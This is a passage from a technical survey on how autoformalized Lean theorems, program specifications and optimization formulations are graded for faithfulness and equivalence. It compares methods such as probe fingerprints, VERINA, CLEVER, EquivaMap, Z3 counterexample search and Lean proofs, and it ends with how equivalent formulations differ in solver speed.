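An unfaithful candidate can pass if the later theorems do not depend on what it leaves out. Suppose the source says that 2x ≤ x² + 1 for every real x, and the candidate says that 2x ≤ x² + 2. A later proof that 2x ≤ x² + 5 still compiles if it derives this from the candidate using a tactic that combines inequalities. Kim and colleagues therefore call a pass evidence of correctness, "not a logical guarantee". The method also cannot test a theorem that nothing else uses yet.

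A faithful candidate can also fail, because the later proofs were written for the original's exact form. A candidate that states b + a = a + b for all a and b has the same content, but a proof that uses it to rewrite x + y may fail because the rewrite now matches y + x. The gap between 80.3% and 38.9% therefore includes differences of form as well as errors of meaning. The default prompt also includes one of the later theorems. When the prompt already contained an informal proof, adding this theorem raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 33.0% to 38.9%. The theorem may have clarified the meaning or only shown which form the project required.

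### Probes from the informal statement

ShadowBench and Testing Accuracy both start from a trusted formalization. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, generate consequences from the informal statement alone:

1. A program makes altered copies of the statement, for example by dropping an assumption or swapping "for all" with "there exists".
2. A language model writes probes, which are further statements intended to tell the original from an altered copy, and predicts how each should relate to a faithful candidate.
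3. A language model translates the probes into Lean, and automatic tactics spend up to 30 seconds on each question of whether the candidate implies a probe or a probe implies the candidate.
4. The score is the weighted share of results that match the predictions. A score of at least 0.93 means acceptance, a score below 0.78 means rejection, and anything between goes to a person.

The pattern of results is the candidate's provability fingerprint. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs, many with deliberately introduced errors, the method detected 89.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful candidates. A language-model judge detected 63.3% of the errors at about the same false-alarm rate, and type-checking detected 11.4%.

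These errors came from the same kinds of alteration that guide the probes, which favors the method. A fairer test used 384 translations by an actual autoformalization system. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with experts was 0.77 for the fingerprints and 0.58 for the judge. Agreement between the two experts was 0.81.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Mohammad and Sheikh define faithfulness as provable equivalence to the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept, which again makes all proved theorems count as equivalent. Their own example is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set K has a maximum. A faulty version is only the claim that for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y. Both statements are theorems, so the faulty one is faithful by their definition.

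Like BEq+, the method can tell true statements apart only because its tactics are weak and stop after 30 seconds. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of the false alarms to incomplete proof attempts and suggest using stronger provers. That would reduce the false alarms, but it would also make true statements harder to tell apart. False candidates are easier to catch soundly because they have false consequences. If the theorem about maxima omits the word "nonempty", the empty set is a counterexample.

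A false statement can still pass if no probe finds a counterexample. In one case, the source says that a group homomorphism is injective if only the identity maps to the identity. The candidate replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and passed. The monoid version is false, though Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention that no probe could detect. One counterexample maps the natural numbers under addition to {0, 1}, where the operation takes the larger number, by sending 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. Only 0 maps to 0, but the map is not injective because 1 and 2 both map to 1.

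### Tests and proofs for program specifications

Specifications are better suited to testing than theorems, which have a single truth value. A specification is true of some input-output pairs and false of others, so a grader can compare it with the reference case by case.

In *VERINA*, Ye and colleagues compare the candidate's precondition P′ and postcondition Q′ with the reference's P and Q:

```
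                 sound               complete
precondition     P → P′              P′ → P
postcondition    (P and Q′) → Q      (P and Q) → Q′
```

Each implication has to hold for all inputs and outputs. A sound specification accepts only correct programs, and a complete one accepts every correct program. A precondition that allows more inputs makes the specification harder to satisfy, because the program has to handle all of them. This is why the precondition rules may look reversed.

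A language-model prover first tries to prove each implication. If the prover fails, the evaluator uses test cases, with a median of 5 correct and 12 incorrect ones per task. For example, suppose a function removes the entry at position k, counting from 0, from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A precondition that requires k to be less than the length minus one wrongly excludes k = 4, and one that allows k to equal the length wrongly admits k = 5. If k = 2, the correct output is 1, 2, 4, 5, but a postcondition that checks only the output's length also accepts 2, 2, 4, 5.

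A counterexample proves that a candidate is wrong, but passing every test shows only that the implication might hold. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, the prover rarely settles whether it does, so most acceptances depend on the tests. A postcondition that is wrong only for lists longer than any in the tests would pass them all.

*CLEVER* accepts a specification only with a Lean proof that it is equivalent to a hidden reference. The system must then write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference. The equivalence theorem has this form:

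```
for every program f:
    (f satisfies the candidate on all inputs)
      ↔ (f satisfies the reference on all inputs)
```

Two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent even if they describe different tasks, because both sides of the equivalence are false for every f. The 2026 audit found two such matches on entries with flawed references. *VERINA*'s tests would usually catch an impossible postcondition, because the postcondition would reject the known correct outputs.

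Scores on both benchmarks have risen, mostly for proving. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of *VERINA*'s 189 tasks and proved 4.9% of the reference programs correct. In *P³* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program and proved it correct for 74.6% of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 72.0%. Both models received the specification, so their scores don't show whether specification writing has improved since o3's 52.3%. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) likewise counts a proof only if the target statement is unchanged.

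Thakur and colleagues found that no system completed more than 1 of *CLEVER*'s 161 problems when given ten minutes per problem. In the 2026 audit, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59. Among the 80 problems whose references the audit judged sound, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 78 but proved only 65 equivalent to the reference. Most of the others were based on a different reading of the description, often about which inputs to allow. For example, a description of a function that returns the largest entry of a list may not mention empty lists.

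Proving a program correct is a poor way to find a bad specification. While writing such proofs, Claude found a fault in 44 of the 81 entries with flawed references or helper definitions. For 34 of the other 37, it proved a program correct against the flawed version.

### Measuring the cost of a consequence

Consequences could serve as the later tasks in the formula for fruitfulness, F(r), but the tests described here do not use them that way, because they record only whether a consequence follows, not how hard it was to obtain. For example, the step from "p divides ab" to "p divides a or b" is immediate from the hypothesis `Prime p`. From `Irreducible p` it needs a further theorem, which takes one line if the library contains it and much more work if not. With a capable prover, both hypotheses pass a pass-or-fail test.

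A test with fixed proofs might fail the `Irreducible` version, but it would also fail versions that differ only in the order of two terms, so failure is weak evidence about effort. ShadowBench's adapters are designed to remove these differences, so a candidate that needed a long adapter gets the same score as one that needed none.

Graders could instead record the effort each proof takes. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of verified Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar per proof. Time and cost can rank the theorems by difficulty even when all of them are proved. But the cost also depends on the prover. Another run, which tried a cheaper language model first, proved the whole benchmark at a third of the recorded cost.

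The choice of consequences matters too. Shadows restate parts of the theorem, and if most take one line to prove, they will rarely separate two faithful candidates. The later theorems that Kim and colleagues use are more promising. To measure fruitfulness with them, a grader would discard the old proofs, have the same prover derive each later theorem from each candidate, and compare the effort required. The grader would first have to exclude unfaithful candidates, because every consequence is easy to prove from a contradictory statement.

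There is some evidence of such differences. *P³* has a system plan its program and proof together, so it can choose a program that is easier to verify. On *VERINA* with Claude Opus 4.7, this solved about nine more tasks than the best alternative, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. One of the alternatives also planned the program but was not allowed to anticipate the proof. For each task, all the methods had the same specification, which many different programs can satisfy.

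For definitions, *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) comes closer to measuring usefulness. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol writes five successive layers of statements that build on a candidate definition. The definition fails if the agent has to revise it, write a wrapper around it, or state something unfaithfully, so a correct but awkward definition can fail. However, the agent only states the later results, without proving them. The verdict is also still yes or no, so a definition that needs one small wrapper gets the same result as one that needs a complete rewrite.

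## Grading optimization formulations

A computer can run an optimization formulation, so most benchmarks grade only its result. They pass the candidate's code to a solver and compare the optimal value with a stored number. This takes little compute and places no limits on the choice of variables, but it accepts some wrong formulations and rejects some correct ones. Several newer methods compare the formulations themselves.

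### Comparing optimal values

The comparison usually allows for rounding. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) lets the two values differ by less than 10⁻⁶. It also passes a candidate if its optimum matches either with or without the whole-number requirement. A workshop formulation that allowed fractions of a table would pass, since its whole-number optimum is still $530. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) likewise ignores errors in the type of a variable.

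A small example shows how a wrong formulation can pass:

```
maximize     3x + 2y     (x and y whole numbers, 0 or more)
subject to   x + y ≤ 4
             x ≤ 3
             y ≤ 3
```

The best plan is x = 3 and y = 1, which earns 11. Suppose a candidate leaves out the last limit. The best plan makes only one unit of y, so the optimum is still 11 and the candidate passes. If the profits change so that the objective becomes 2x + 3y, the correct formulation gives x = 1 and y = 3, which earns 11. The faulty one gives x = 0 and y = 4, which earns 12 but breaks the missing limit. A company that reused the faulty formulation with the new profits would get a plan it could not carry out.

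In the same example, comparing optimal values can also miss a different mistake. A candidate that keeps all three limits but swaps the two profits also has an optimum of 11. Its plan is x = 1 and y = 3, which earns only 9 at the true profits.

Correct formulations can fail too. If the candidate states profits in cents, its optimum is 1,100, which does not match. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) makes the same point with a factory whose profits are in another currency. The paper also gives the factory problem's dual, a standard transformation in which the variables are prices for scarce hours. Both versions have an optimum of 780, so the dual would pass even though its variables are not the quantities to produce.

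One remedy is to compare values on several sets of data. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five random data sets per problem. For more than 60% of the formulations, the random data left no feasible solution, so there were no values to compare. Among the rest, 5.9% of pairs got different verdicts on different data sets. More careful sampling would probably avoid many of the infeasible cases, but someone would have to design it for each problem.

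### Errors in the stored answers

The stored answers are unreliable. Besides the errors in NL4Opt, Xiao and colleagues found errors in at least 54.0% of IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from industry. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) cites error rates of at least 8.13% and 23.7% for the two parts of MAMO, a 2024 benchmark. Many researchers now use cleaned versions. The last column of the table gives the number of validated problems in *OptiSkill* (2026).

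| Benchmark | Original test problems | Reported error rate | Problems in *OptiSkill* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | at least 26.4% | 213 |
| MAMO, easy part | 652 | at least 8.13% | 545 |
| MAMO, complex part | 211 | at least 23.7% | 111 |
| IndustryOR | 100 | at least 54.0% | 42 |

For *OptiMind* (2025), optimization experts spent a month cleaning benchmarks, making four passes over each. They found errors in 50% of the original IndustryOR problems and 41% of those in the OptMATH benchmark. Some problems had a wrong stored solution. Others lacked data, had no feasible solution, were ambiguous, or left it unclear whether the variables had to be integers. *Solver-Informed RL* had already corrected IndustryOR, but the experts found five remaining issues in that version.

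A system that formulated every original problem sensibly would therefore fail many of them. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because "IndustryOR" may mean 100 original problems, 100 corrected ones or a selection of 42.

*Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling*, the 2026 conference version of *ORGEval*, gives a best accuracy of 54.82% on Bench4Opt, a set of 394 problem descriptions. The 2025 version has the same figure for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, so the figure is weak evidence of how newer systems perform.

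*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, July 2026) tested three newer models on 346 of those descriptions. Value comparison found a match for 169 of 245 formulations by GPT-5.4 (69%), 108 of 159 by Qwen3.5 (68%) and 54 of 116 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (47%). These figures exclude code that did not run and comparisons that gave no result. The percentages may be too low, because in at least one case the program compared relaxations, whose optimal values can differ even when the whole-number optima agree.

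### Matching variables

*EquivaMap* (2025) checks the candidate's plan instead of its value:

1. A language model reads both formulations and proposes linear formulas that compute the reference's variables from the candidate's.
2. A solver finds an optimal plan for the candidate.
3. The grader converts this plan with the formulas and checks that the result is feasible and optimal for the reference.

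In the version of the workshop problem where e counts the chairs beyond two per table, the optimal plan is t = 4 and e = 2. The formula c = 2t + e converts this to 4 tables and 10 chairs, which is optimal for the original formulation, so this version passes. A candidate with profits in cents also passes, because changing the units does not affect the best plan. The candidate with swapped profits fails, as long as the language model matches x with x and y with y.

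The candidate without the limit on y still passes because its plan, x = 3 and y = 1, is also feasible and optimal for the reference. Checking a single plan cannot reveal an error in a constraint that has no effect on that plan.

### Comparing graphs

Wang and colleagues compare the structure of the two formulations without solving either. They represent a formulation as a graph with one node for each variable and one for each constraint. A line connects each variable to every constraint that contains it and is labeled with the variable's coefficient in that constraint. Each node stores the remaining details, such as a constraint's limit or a variable's profit.

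The program colors each node according to these details, then repeatedly updates the color using the colors of the node's neighbors. If the two graphs end up with different collections of colors, they are different. Different graphs can sometimes end up with the same collection, but Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under a condition that all the Bench4Opt references satisfy. The comparison took an average of 32 seconds on 25 problems that no solver had yet solved.

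The test detects a missing limit because the graph lacks a node. But the only differences it allows from the reference are renaming and reordering. Wang and colleagues deliberately reject formulations that add slack variables, which measure the unused part of a limit, because such variables change the physical meaning given in the problem description. The workshop formulation with e would also fail. In effect, a candidate has to use the same representation as the reference.

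This strictness may affect the scores. Bench4Opt describes each problem in two ways, one that names the decision variables and the objective and one that leaves them to the answerer. DeepSeek-V3 scored 63.45% with the first and 46.19% with the second. Much of the drop may come from real errors, but some may come from correct formulations that were marked wrong because they used different variables.

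A graph without variable names also loses the connection between each variable and the real quantity it stands for. The candidate with swapped profits has exactly the same graph as the reference once x and y are exchanged, so the test accepts it even though its solution gives the wrong quantities.

### Searching for a counterexample

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026), in *SOVER*, also have a language model match the variables, but the verdict comes from Z3, an SMT solver like the one that compared formalizations of the Texas rules. After rewriting both formulations in the same variables, Z3 looks for either of two counterexamples:

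- a plan that is feasible in one formulation but not in the other
- two feasible plans that the objectives rank in different orders

If neither exists, the two formulations have the same optimal plans under that matching. Z3 would find x = 0 and y = 4 for the candidate without the limit on y. A candidate that states profits in cents would pass, since multiplying every profit by 100 doesn't change how the plans rank.

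Bhattacharyya and Baranwal tested the method on 2,178 pairs of original and altered formulations. It classified 2,173 pairs correctly, while *EquivaMap* classified 1,935 (88.8%) correctly when they reran it. *EquivaMap*'s errors were concentrated in pairs that required matching variables precisely. When the alteration replaced variables with linear combinations, *EquivaMap* classified 186 of 243 pairs correctly and the new method classified all 243 correctly. When the alteration rescaled the objective, *EquivaMap* classified 166 of 243 correctly and the new method 242.

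On 243 pairs in which the altered version drops constraints, the new method scored 241 and *EquivaMap* scored 197. It is unclear how many of these pairs resemble the example with the missing limit. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal describe the dropped constraints as inactive at the optimum, while *EquivaMap* describes them as tight, meaning they hold with equality there.

The Z3 step took 0.03 seconds per pair, out of about 7 seconds in total. These problems are small, however, and the time can grow exponentially for industrial formulations with thousands of integer variables.

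The table applies the definitions of the four methods to altered versions of the small example, assuming that the language model matches each variable with the one that has the same meaning. In the fourth row, z is the number of units by which y falls short of its limit. The last row requires x + y = 4 instead of x + y ≤ 4. This doesn't change the optimum when both profits are positive, because leaving capacity unused never increases profit.

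| Candidate | Correct? | Optimal value | Variable matching | Graph | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits y ≤ 3 | no | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Swaps the profits | no | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Uses cents | yes | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Replaces y with 3 − z | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Requires x + y = 4 | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |

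Z3 rejects the last candidate because the plan of making nothing is feasible in the reference but not in the candidate. Modelers sometimes exclude inferior plans like this on purpose so that the solver has fewer to consider, but a test of equal feasible sets counts the exclusion as an error.

### Proofs that cover all data

A formulation can also be correct for the tested data and wrong for other data. The Z3 method can treat prices and limits as unknowns, but it fixes the size of the problem. Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, instead have an AI agent write both formulations in Lean and prove a claim about every possible set of data. The proof has to provide three things:

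- a way to convert any feasible plan for the reference into one for the candidate
- a way to convert any feasible plan for the candidate back
- a strictly increasing function that turns the reference's objective values into the candidate's (for cents, multiplication by 100)

One of their examples concerns the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. An AI system called EvoCut proposes extra constraints meant to make formulations of problems like this easier to solve. One of its constraints forbids a closed loop through the first city and two others. This is harmless with four or more cities, because no complete tour contains such a loop, but with three cities the loop is itself a complete tour, and the constraint removes it. EvoCut had checked its constraints only by running them on particular problems. Robbins and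 colleagues found five invalid constraints among its proposals and four invalid reformulations from another team.

They then compared methods on 54 pairs of formulations, 42 of them valid. Both new methods and *EquivaMap* used Claude Opus 5.

| Method | Correct verdicts, of 54 | Invalid pairs accepted, of 12 | Average cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 45 | 7 | not reported |
| *EquivaMap* | 44 | 5 | $0.03 |
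| Lean proof | 54 | 0 | $1.18 |
| Language model's opinion, without a proof | 54 | 0 | $0.05 |

*EquivaMap* did slightly worse than plain value comparison here. It rejected five valid pairs that needed a nonlinear conversion between plans, which its linear formulas cannot express. The pairs include deliberately difficult cases, so these error rates may not be typical.

Surprisingly, the language model in the last row was right every time in three runs when it received the same definition of a valid reformulation and a complete list of assumptions. When it had to supply the unstated assumptions itself, its accuracy fell to 93.2%. The expensive method was therefore no more accurate on this test, but it produces a proof that Lean can check. That proof is reliable only if the Lean versions of the two formulations are correct. A doctoral student in operations research reviewed all 109 Lean formulations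 in the dataset and found no errors.

The test counted a failed attempt to find a proof as a rejection. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the prover, accuracy was only 79.6%, partly because the model could not prove some valid pairs.

Robbins and colleagues restricted the comparison to NP-hard problems, which have no known fast general solution method. If a problem were easy, the conversion back could solve the reference without using the candidate's plan, much as a proof that two theorems are equivalent can avoid using one of them. The definition rules this out by requiring the conversion back to be fast, but the Lean proof does not cover that requirement. Robbins and colleagues report that every such conversion in their experiments met it.

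Their definition also rejects the candidate that requires x + y = 4. The reference allows a plan that earns nothing, but every plan the candidate allows earns 9, 10 or 11, so the objective values cannot correspond. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a weaker definition that would preserve only the optimal plans.

### Generated tests

The methods so far all need a trusted answer, but Zadorojniy and colleagues use language models to write tests from the problem description alone. One agent defines a common format for the plan that any formulation must return, and another writes tests in terms of that format. A third writes a formulation, and the process repeats until that formulation passes the tests or the attempts run out. Since the tests refer to items in the plan, such as tables and chairs, rather than to particular variables, a candidate can use any representation.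 For the small example, a test could set the profits to 2 and 3 and check that the plan contains at most three units of y.

A fourth agent planted a fault in one constraint of each formulation to measure how thorough the tests were. On 97 problems with two runs each, the tests caught 76% of the faults when OpenAI's o1-preview did every step, and 69% when the weaker GPT-4o wrote the formulations.

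Zadorojniy and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the detection rate. If d of the m constraints hold with equality at the optimum, a fault in a randomly chosen constraint is detected with probability at least d/m. This assumes that the tests check the optimum and that a fault in any of those d constraints makes the original plan infeasible. In the small example, x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3 hold with equality, so the bound is 2/3. Detecting a fault in the remaining constraint, y ≤ 3, whose absence went unnoticed, would require different data.

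They also tried the tests on nine formulations from a separate run, chosen because their optimal values disagreed with the benchmark's stored answers. On inspection, seven were correct and two were wrong. The tests rejected both wrong formulations, passed five of the correct ones and rejected the other two. Comparing values would have rejected all nine. This selection makes value comparison look unusually bad, but the results show that a disagreement with a stored answer is worth investigating before marking the formulation wrong.

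### Seven relations instead of one verdict

Zhu and Xu's *ModelEquivBench* reports on seven separate relations between two formulations, labeled E0 to E6, without an overall verdict on whether they are equivalent.

| Relation | Question |
|---|---|
| E0 | Does the code run and produce a formulation that the evaluator can read exactly? |
| E1 | Is there an acceptable matching between the two sets of variables? |
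| E2 | Under that matching, are the feasible sets equal? |
| E3 | If the candidate has extra variables, are the feasible sets equal once those are ignored? |
| E4 | Do the two objectives rank feasible plans in the same order? |
| E5 | Are the optimal values equal? |
| E6 | Do the optimal plans correspond one to one? |

E0 and E1 are preparation for the rest. Whether E2 or E3 applies depends on whether the candidate has extra variables. The others can hold or fail in many combinations, as the small example shows. Using cents preserves everything except the optimal value (E5). Omitting the limit on y changes the feasible set (E2), but with the original profits it preserves the ranking, the optimal value and the best plan. Minimizing instead of maximizing preserves the feasible set but reverses the ranking (E4). Swapping the profits preserves the feasible set and the optimal value but changes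 the best plan (E6).

That last result depends on matching x with x. The evaluator uses no language model and also tries matchings based on structure alone, so it could match x with y. The candidate with swapped profits would then agree with the reference on every relation that applies.

Each definite answer comes with evidence that a separate program checks in exact arithmetic. To prove that one feasible set lies inside another, the evaluator derives each constraint of the second from those of the first. For instance, adding x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3 gives 2x + y ≤ 7, so every plan that satisfies the first two constraints satisfies the third. The evidence is the multipliers applied to the constraints before adding them, here 1 and 1. To disprove containment, the evaluator gives a plan that is in the first set but not the second.

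Sometimes the evaluator can find neither a multiplier that proves one constraint from another nor a counterexample. For a whole number x, the constraints 2x ≤ 5 and x ≤ 2 allow the same values, so there is no counterexample. But halving the first constraint gives only x ≤ 2.5, and no other multiplier proves the second. If every variable is a yes-or-no choice, the evaluator can settle a small case by listing all the combinations. For other whole-number variables, it may have to answer "unknown".

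Zhu and Xu distinguish this from timing out after 120 seconds and from unsupported features such as a squared term in the objective. A relation that makes no sense for a pair is "not applicable", and one the evaluator never reached because an earlier step failed is "absent". None of these outcomes counts as an error.

The evaluator can never answer "false" for E1 or E6. If it finds no matching of variables, E1 is unknown, because a matching may exist outside the limited set it tried. E6 is unknown unless the evaluator proves it true. E2 can be false only if the evaluator has tried every matching of the permitted kind and found a counterexample for each, which it attempts only for problems with at most seven variables, none of them yes-or-no.

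The experiment used 173 problems from Bench4Opt, each described in two ways. Each language model had one attempt at each of the 346 cases.

| Outcome | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runnable formulation | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Variables matched | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| Feasible sets proved equal | 108 | 41 | 84 |
| Feasible sets proved different | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Optimal values proved equal | 107 | 36 | 79 |
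| Optimal values proved different | 42 | 31 | 22 |
| Optimal plans proved to correspond | 70 | 16 | 58 |
| Runnable, but provably wrong on some relation | 49 | 35 | 25 |
| Rejected by graph comparison despite equal feasible sets | 25 | 8 | 18 |

A benchmark that checked only whether code runs would have passed all 109 formulations in the second-to-last row. But 95 of them are in that row because their optimal values differ from the reference's, which ordinary value comparison is designed to catch. A change of units would also make the values differ, so a formulation that is "wrong on some relation" is not always unfaithful.

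The graph comparison was Zhu and Xu's own version of the *ORGEval* method. It rejected 51 of the 233 pairs with equal feasible sets, or about 22%. Some of those rejections may be justified, because the objectives could still differ.

Value comparison never reported a match for any of the 13 pairs whose feasible sets provably differed, but so few pairs are only weak evidence in its favor. Even after matching the variables, the evaluator determined whether the feasible sets were equal in only 35% to 53% of cases, depending on the language model. It never reached a verdict on E3, so the experiment provides no evidence about candidates with extra variables. The evaluator also assumes the reference is correct and does not compare either formulation with the problem description.

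In one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cases, both formulations have five yes-or-no variables and 18 inequalities. The evaluator checked all 32 combinations and proved that the formulations allow the same plans. It also proved that their rankings, optimal values and optimal plans agree. Graph comparison still rejected the pair. Value comparison did too, because it used the relaxations, which have different optima. A difference between relaxations can affect how long a solver takes, but none of the seven relations records it.

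## Solving time of equivalent formulations

A solver may need hundreds of times as long for one formulation as for another, even when both allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. This is often because their relaxations, which drop the whole-number requirement, differ. Solvers use the relaxation's optimum as a limit on how good any whole-number plan could be, and the closer this limit is to the value of the best such plan, the more of the search they can skip.

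### Branching and bounds

Most solvers for mixed-integer programs use a method called branch and bound. For the workshop, the solver first solves the relaxation, whose best plan is about 4.4 tables and 8.9 chairs. The number of tables must be whole, so the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with at most 4 tables and one with at least 5, and solves the relaxation of each. The first branch gives 4 tables and 10 chairs, for $530. The second has no feasible plan, because 5 tables and 10 chairs would take 45 hours. The search ends after solving three relaxations.

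In larger problems the solver has to split most branches again, and their number can grow exponentially. Bounds limit this growth. Suppose the solver is minimizing cost and already has a plan that costs 200. If the relaxation of a branch has a minimum cost of 210, every whole-number plan in that branch costs at least 210, so the solver can discard the branch. Another formulation of the same problem might give a bound of only 150 for that branch, and the solver would have to keep searching it. One relaxation is tighter than another if its bound is closer to the true optimum.

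### Combined and separate constraints

Suppose a company can open two warehouses, at a cost of 100 each, to serve ten customers. Five customers are free to serve from the first warehouse and cost 1,000 each to serve from the second. For the other five it is the reverse. Let yⱼ be 1 if warehouse j is open and 0 if not, and let xᵢⱼ be the share of customer i's goods that comes from warehouse j. There are two ways to rule out deliveries from a closed warehouse:

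```
combined   x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + ... + x₁₀ⱼ ≤ 10·yⱼ   for each warehouse j
separate   xᵢⱼ ≤ yⱼ                         for each customer i and warehouse j
```

When yⱼ is 0 or 1, the two versions allow the same plans. The best plan is to open both warehouses for 200, since opening only one would cost 100 plus 5,000 for deliveries.

In the relaxation, a warehouse can be half open. Under the combined constraint, a half-open warehouse can serve 10 × ½ = 5 customers, which covers the five it serves for free. Opening half of each warehouse costs 100, so the bound is 100. Under the separate constraints, a half-open warehouse can supply only half of each customer's goods. Supplying the other half to its five customers from the other warehouse would cost 2,500 and save only 50 in opening costs. The relaxation's optimal solution therefore has both warehouses fully open and costs 200, which is the true optimum,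 so the solver needs no branching.

With the combined constraints and no other techniques, the solver needs five relaxations. The first gives 100. Closing the first warehouse gives 5,100. Opening it gives 150, with the second still half open. Closing the second then gives 5,100, and opening it gives 200.

The gap grows with the number of warehouses. With 20 warehouses, each able to serve five customers of its own for free, the combined constraint limits the number of customers each warehouse serves to 100 times the fraction of it that is open. Each warehouse needs to be only one-twentieth open to serve its five customers, so the relaxation's optimal cost is still 100. The true optimum is 2,000, which the separate constraints still give exactly.

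An unnecessarily large constant causes the same trouble elsewhere. In an example from *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), x can never exceed 6, and a yes-or-no variable z must force x ≤ 2 when z = 1. Both x ≤ 2 + 8(1 − z) and x ≤ 2 + 4(1 − z) are correct, but at z = ½ the first allows x to reach 6 and the second only 4.

The tighter relaxation requires more constraints. The ten-customer example has 2 combined constraints or 20 separate ones, and a problem with 300 warehouses and 600 customers has 300 or 180,000. Solving time depends on both the number of relaxations solved and the time each one takes, so a formulation with fewer branches can still be slower.

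### A search for faster formulations

Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FormuEvo*, built a system that looks for fast formulations by trial and error. It starts from a problem description and a simple formulation written as Python code:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, writes eight variants.
2. Gurobi, a commercial solver, runs each variant on 100 small instances (an instance is one set of data). If a variant fails to run or its optimal values do not match the known ones, it gets one repair attempt.
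3. A language model reads the solver's statistics, such as the relaxation bound and the number of branches, and suggests what is slowing the solver down.
4. Guided by this diagnosis, a language model combines two good variants or alters one.
5. The eight fastest variants survive, and the process repeats for five generations.

The tests covered the traveling salesman problem, job-shop scheduling, bin packing, capacitated warehouse location and the quadratic assignment problem, each with 100 test instances at three levels of difficulty. They also included two less familiar problems. Every run used Gurobi 10.0 with a limit of 600 seconds. The language models cost about $2 on the traveling salesman problem. The average times below are shifted geometric means, which give a few very slow instances less influence than an ordinary average does.

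### The tightest relaxation can be the slowest

The traveling salesman formulations all have a yes-or-no variable for each possible leg of the tour and require the salesman to enter and leave every city once. These rules still permit several separate loops instead of one tour. The textbook formulation, from 1960, prevents this by giving each city a position number that must rise along the route. A formulation from 1978 tracks a flow of goods. The salesman leaves the first city with one parcel for each other city and drops one at every stop, so a loop that misses the first city would have no parcels to deliver. The third formulation in the table, from 2018, uses products of flow and ordering variables, and according to Yuan and colleagues it has the tightest relaxation known.

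| Formulation | 30 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | Solved at 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.96 s | 6.2 s | 95 s | 62 of 100 |
| Flow | 0.31 s | 1.0 s | 8.3 s | 100 of 100 |
| Tightest relaxation | 3.3 s | 84 s | 600 s | 0 of 100 |
| Found by FormuEvo | 0.14 s | 0.56 s | 3.9 s | 100 of 100 |

The formulation with the tightest relaxation is so large that the solver never finished in time. FormuEvo's version keeps the flow and adds constraints against short loops. These constraints rule out every loop of two cities and every loop of three that includes the first city, but they rule out other loops of three or four only among nearby cities. The last column shows the fruitfulness F(r), measured directly with the 100 instances as equally weighted tasks and a budget of 600 seconds. The first three formulations score 0.62, 1 and 0.

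The warehouse results also don't fit the textbook lesson that separate constraints are better. With 300 warehouses of limited capacity and 600 customers, solving took an average of 87 seconds with the combined constraints and 113 seconds with the separate ones. The combined constraints were faster at both smaller sizes too.

Besides the 180,000 constraints, one likely reason is that modern solvers add constraints called cuts during the search. A cut removes the current fractional solution without removing any whole-number plan. A solver that starts with the combined constraints can add only the few separate ones it needs.

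Yuan and colleagues describe the separate constraints as a replacement for the combined capacity constraint, so their version presumably keeps only a plain capacity limit that does not involve yⱼ. Suppose a warehouse can hold 100 units and ten customers want 50 each. If a fractional plan sends 10 units to each customer, the warehouse is full, and the combined constraint requires it to be fully open, while the separate constraints require it to be only one-fifth open. Neither relaxation is always tighter, and a stronger formulation would include both kinds of constraint. FormuEvo's own version, which averaged 44 seconds, keeps the combined constraints and adds others, such as a requirement that the open warehouses together have room for the total demand.

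Tightening did help a lot on the quadratic assignment problem, which places facilities to keep heavy traffic between them over short distances. A task from Li and colleagues shows why. It assigns departments to cities, with a cost for communication between departments and a variable for every combination of two departments and two cities. GPT-5.5 required each variable to be at least the sum of the two assignments minus 1. If the relaxation splits two departments evenly between the same two cities, that minimum is ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, so all four variables can be zero and the communication cost disappears. The expert version requires the four to add up to 1. GPT-5.5's version took about 178 times as long to solve. In the FormuEvo tests, the same kind of tightening raised the number of hard assignment instances solved from 0 to 97 of 100.

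Bin packing, which fits items into as few identical bins as possible, has a different bottleneck. The textbook formulation records which item goes into which numbered bin. With ten bins in use, every packing appears in 3,628,800 versions that differ only in the numbering, and the solver may waste time on many of them. FormuEvo's formulation counts how many items of each weight go into bins already filled to a given level, so it needs no bin numbers. The solver solved all 100 hard instances with this formulation, in 0.84 seconds on average, and 28 of them with the textbook formulation.

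Elsewhere the gains were smaller. On hard instances, FormuEvo beat the best existing formulation by 13% on job-shop scheduling and 9% on quadratic assignment.

### Errors that the speed tests did not reveal

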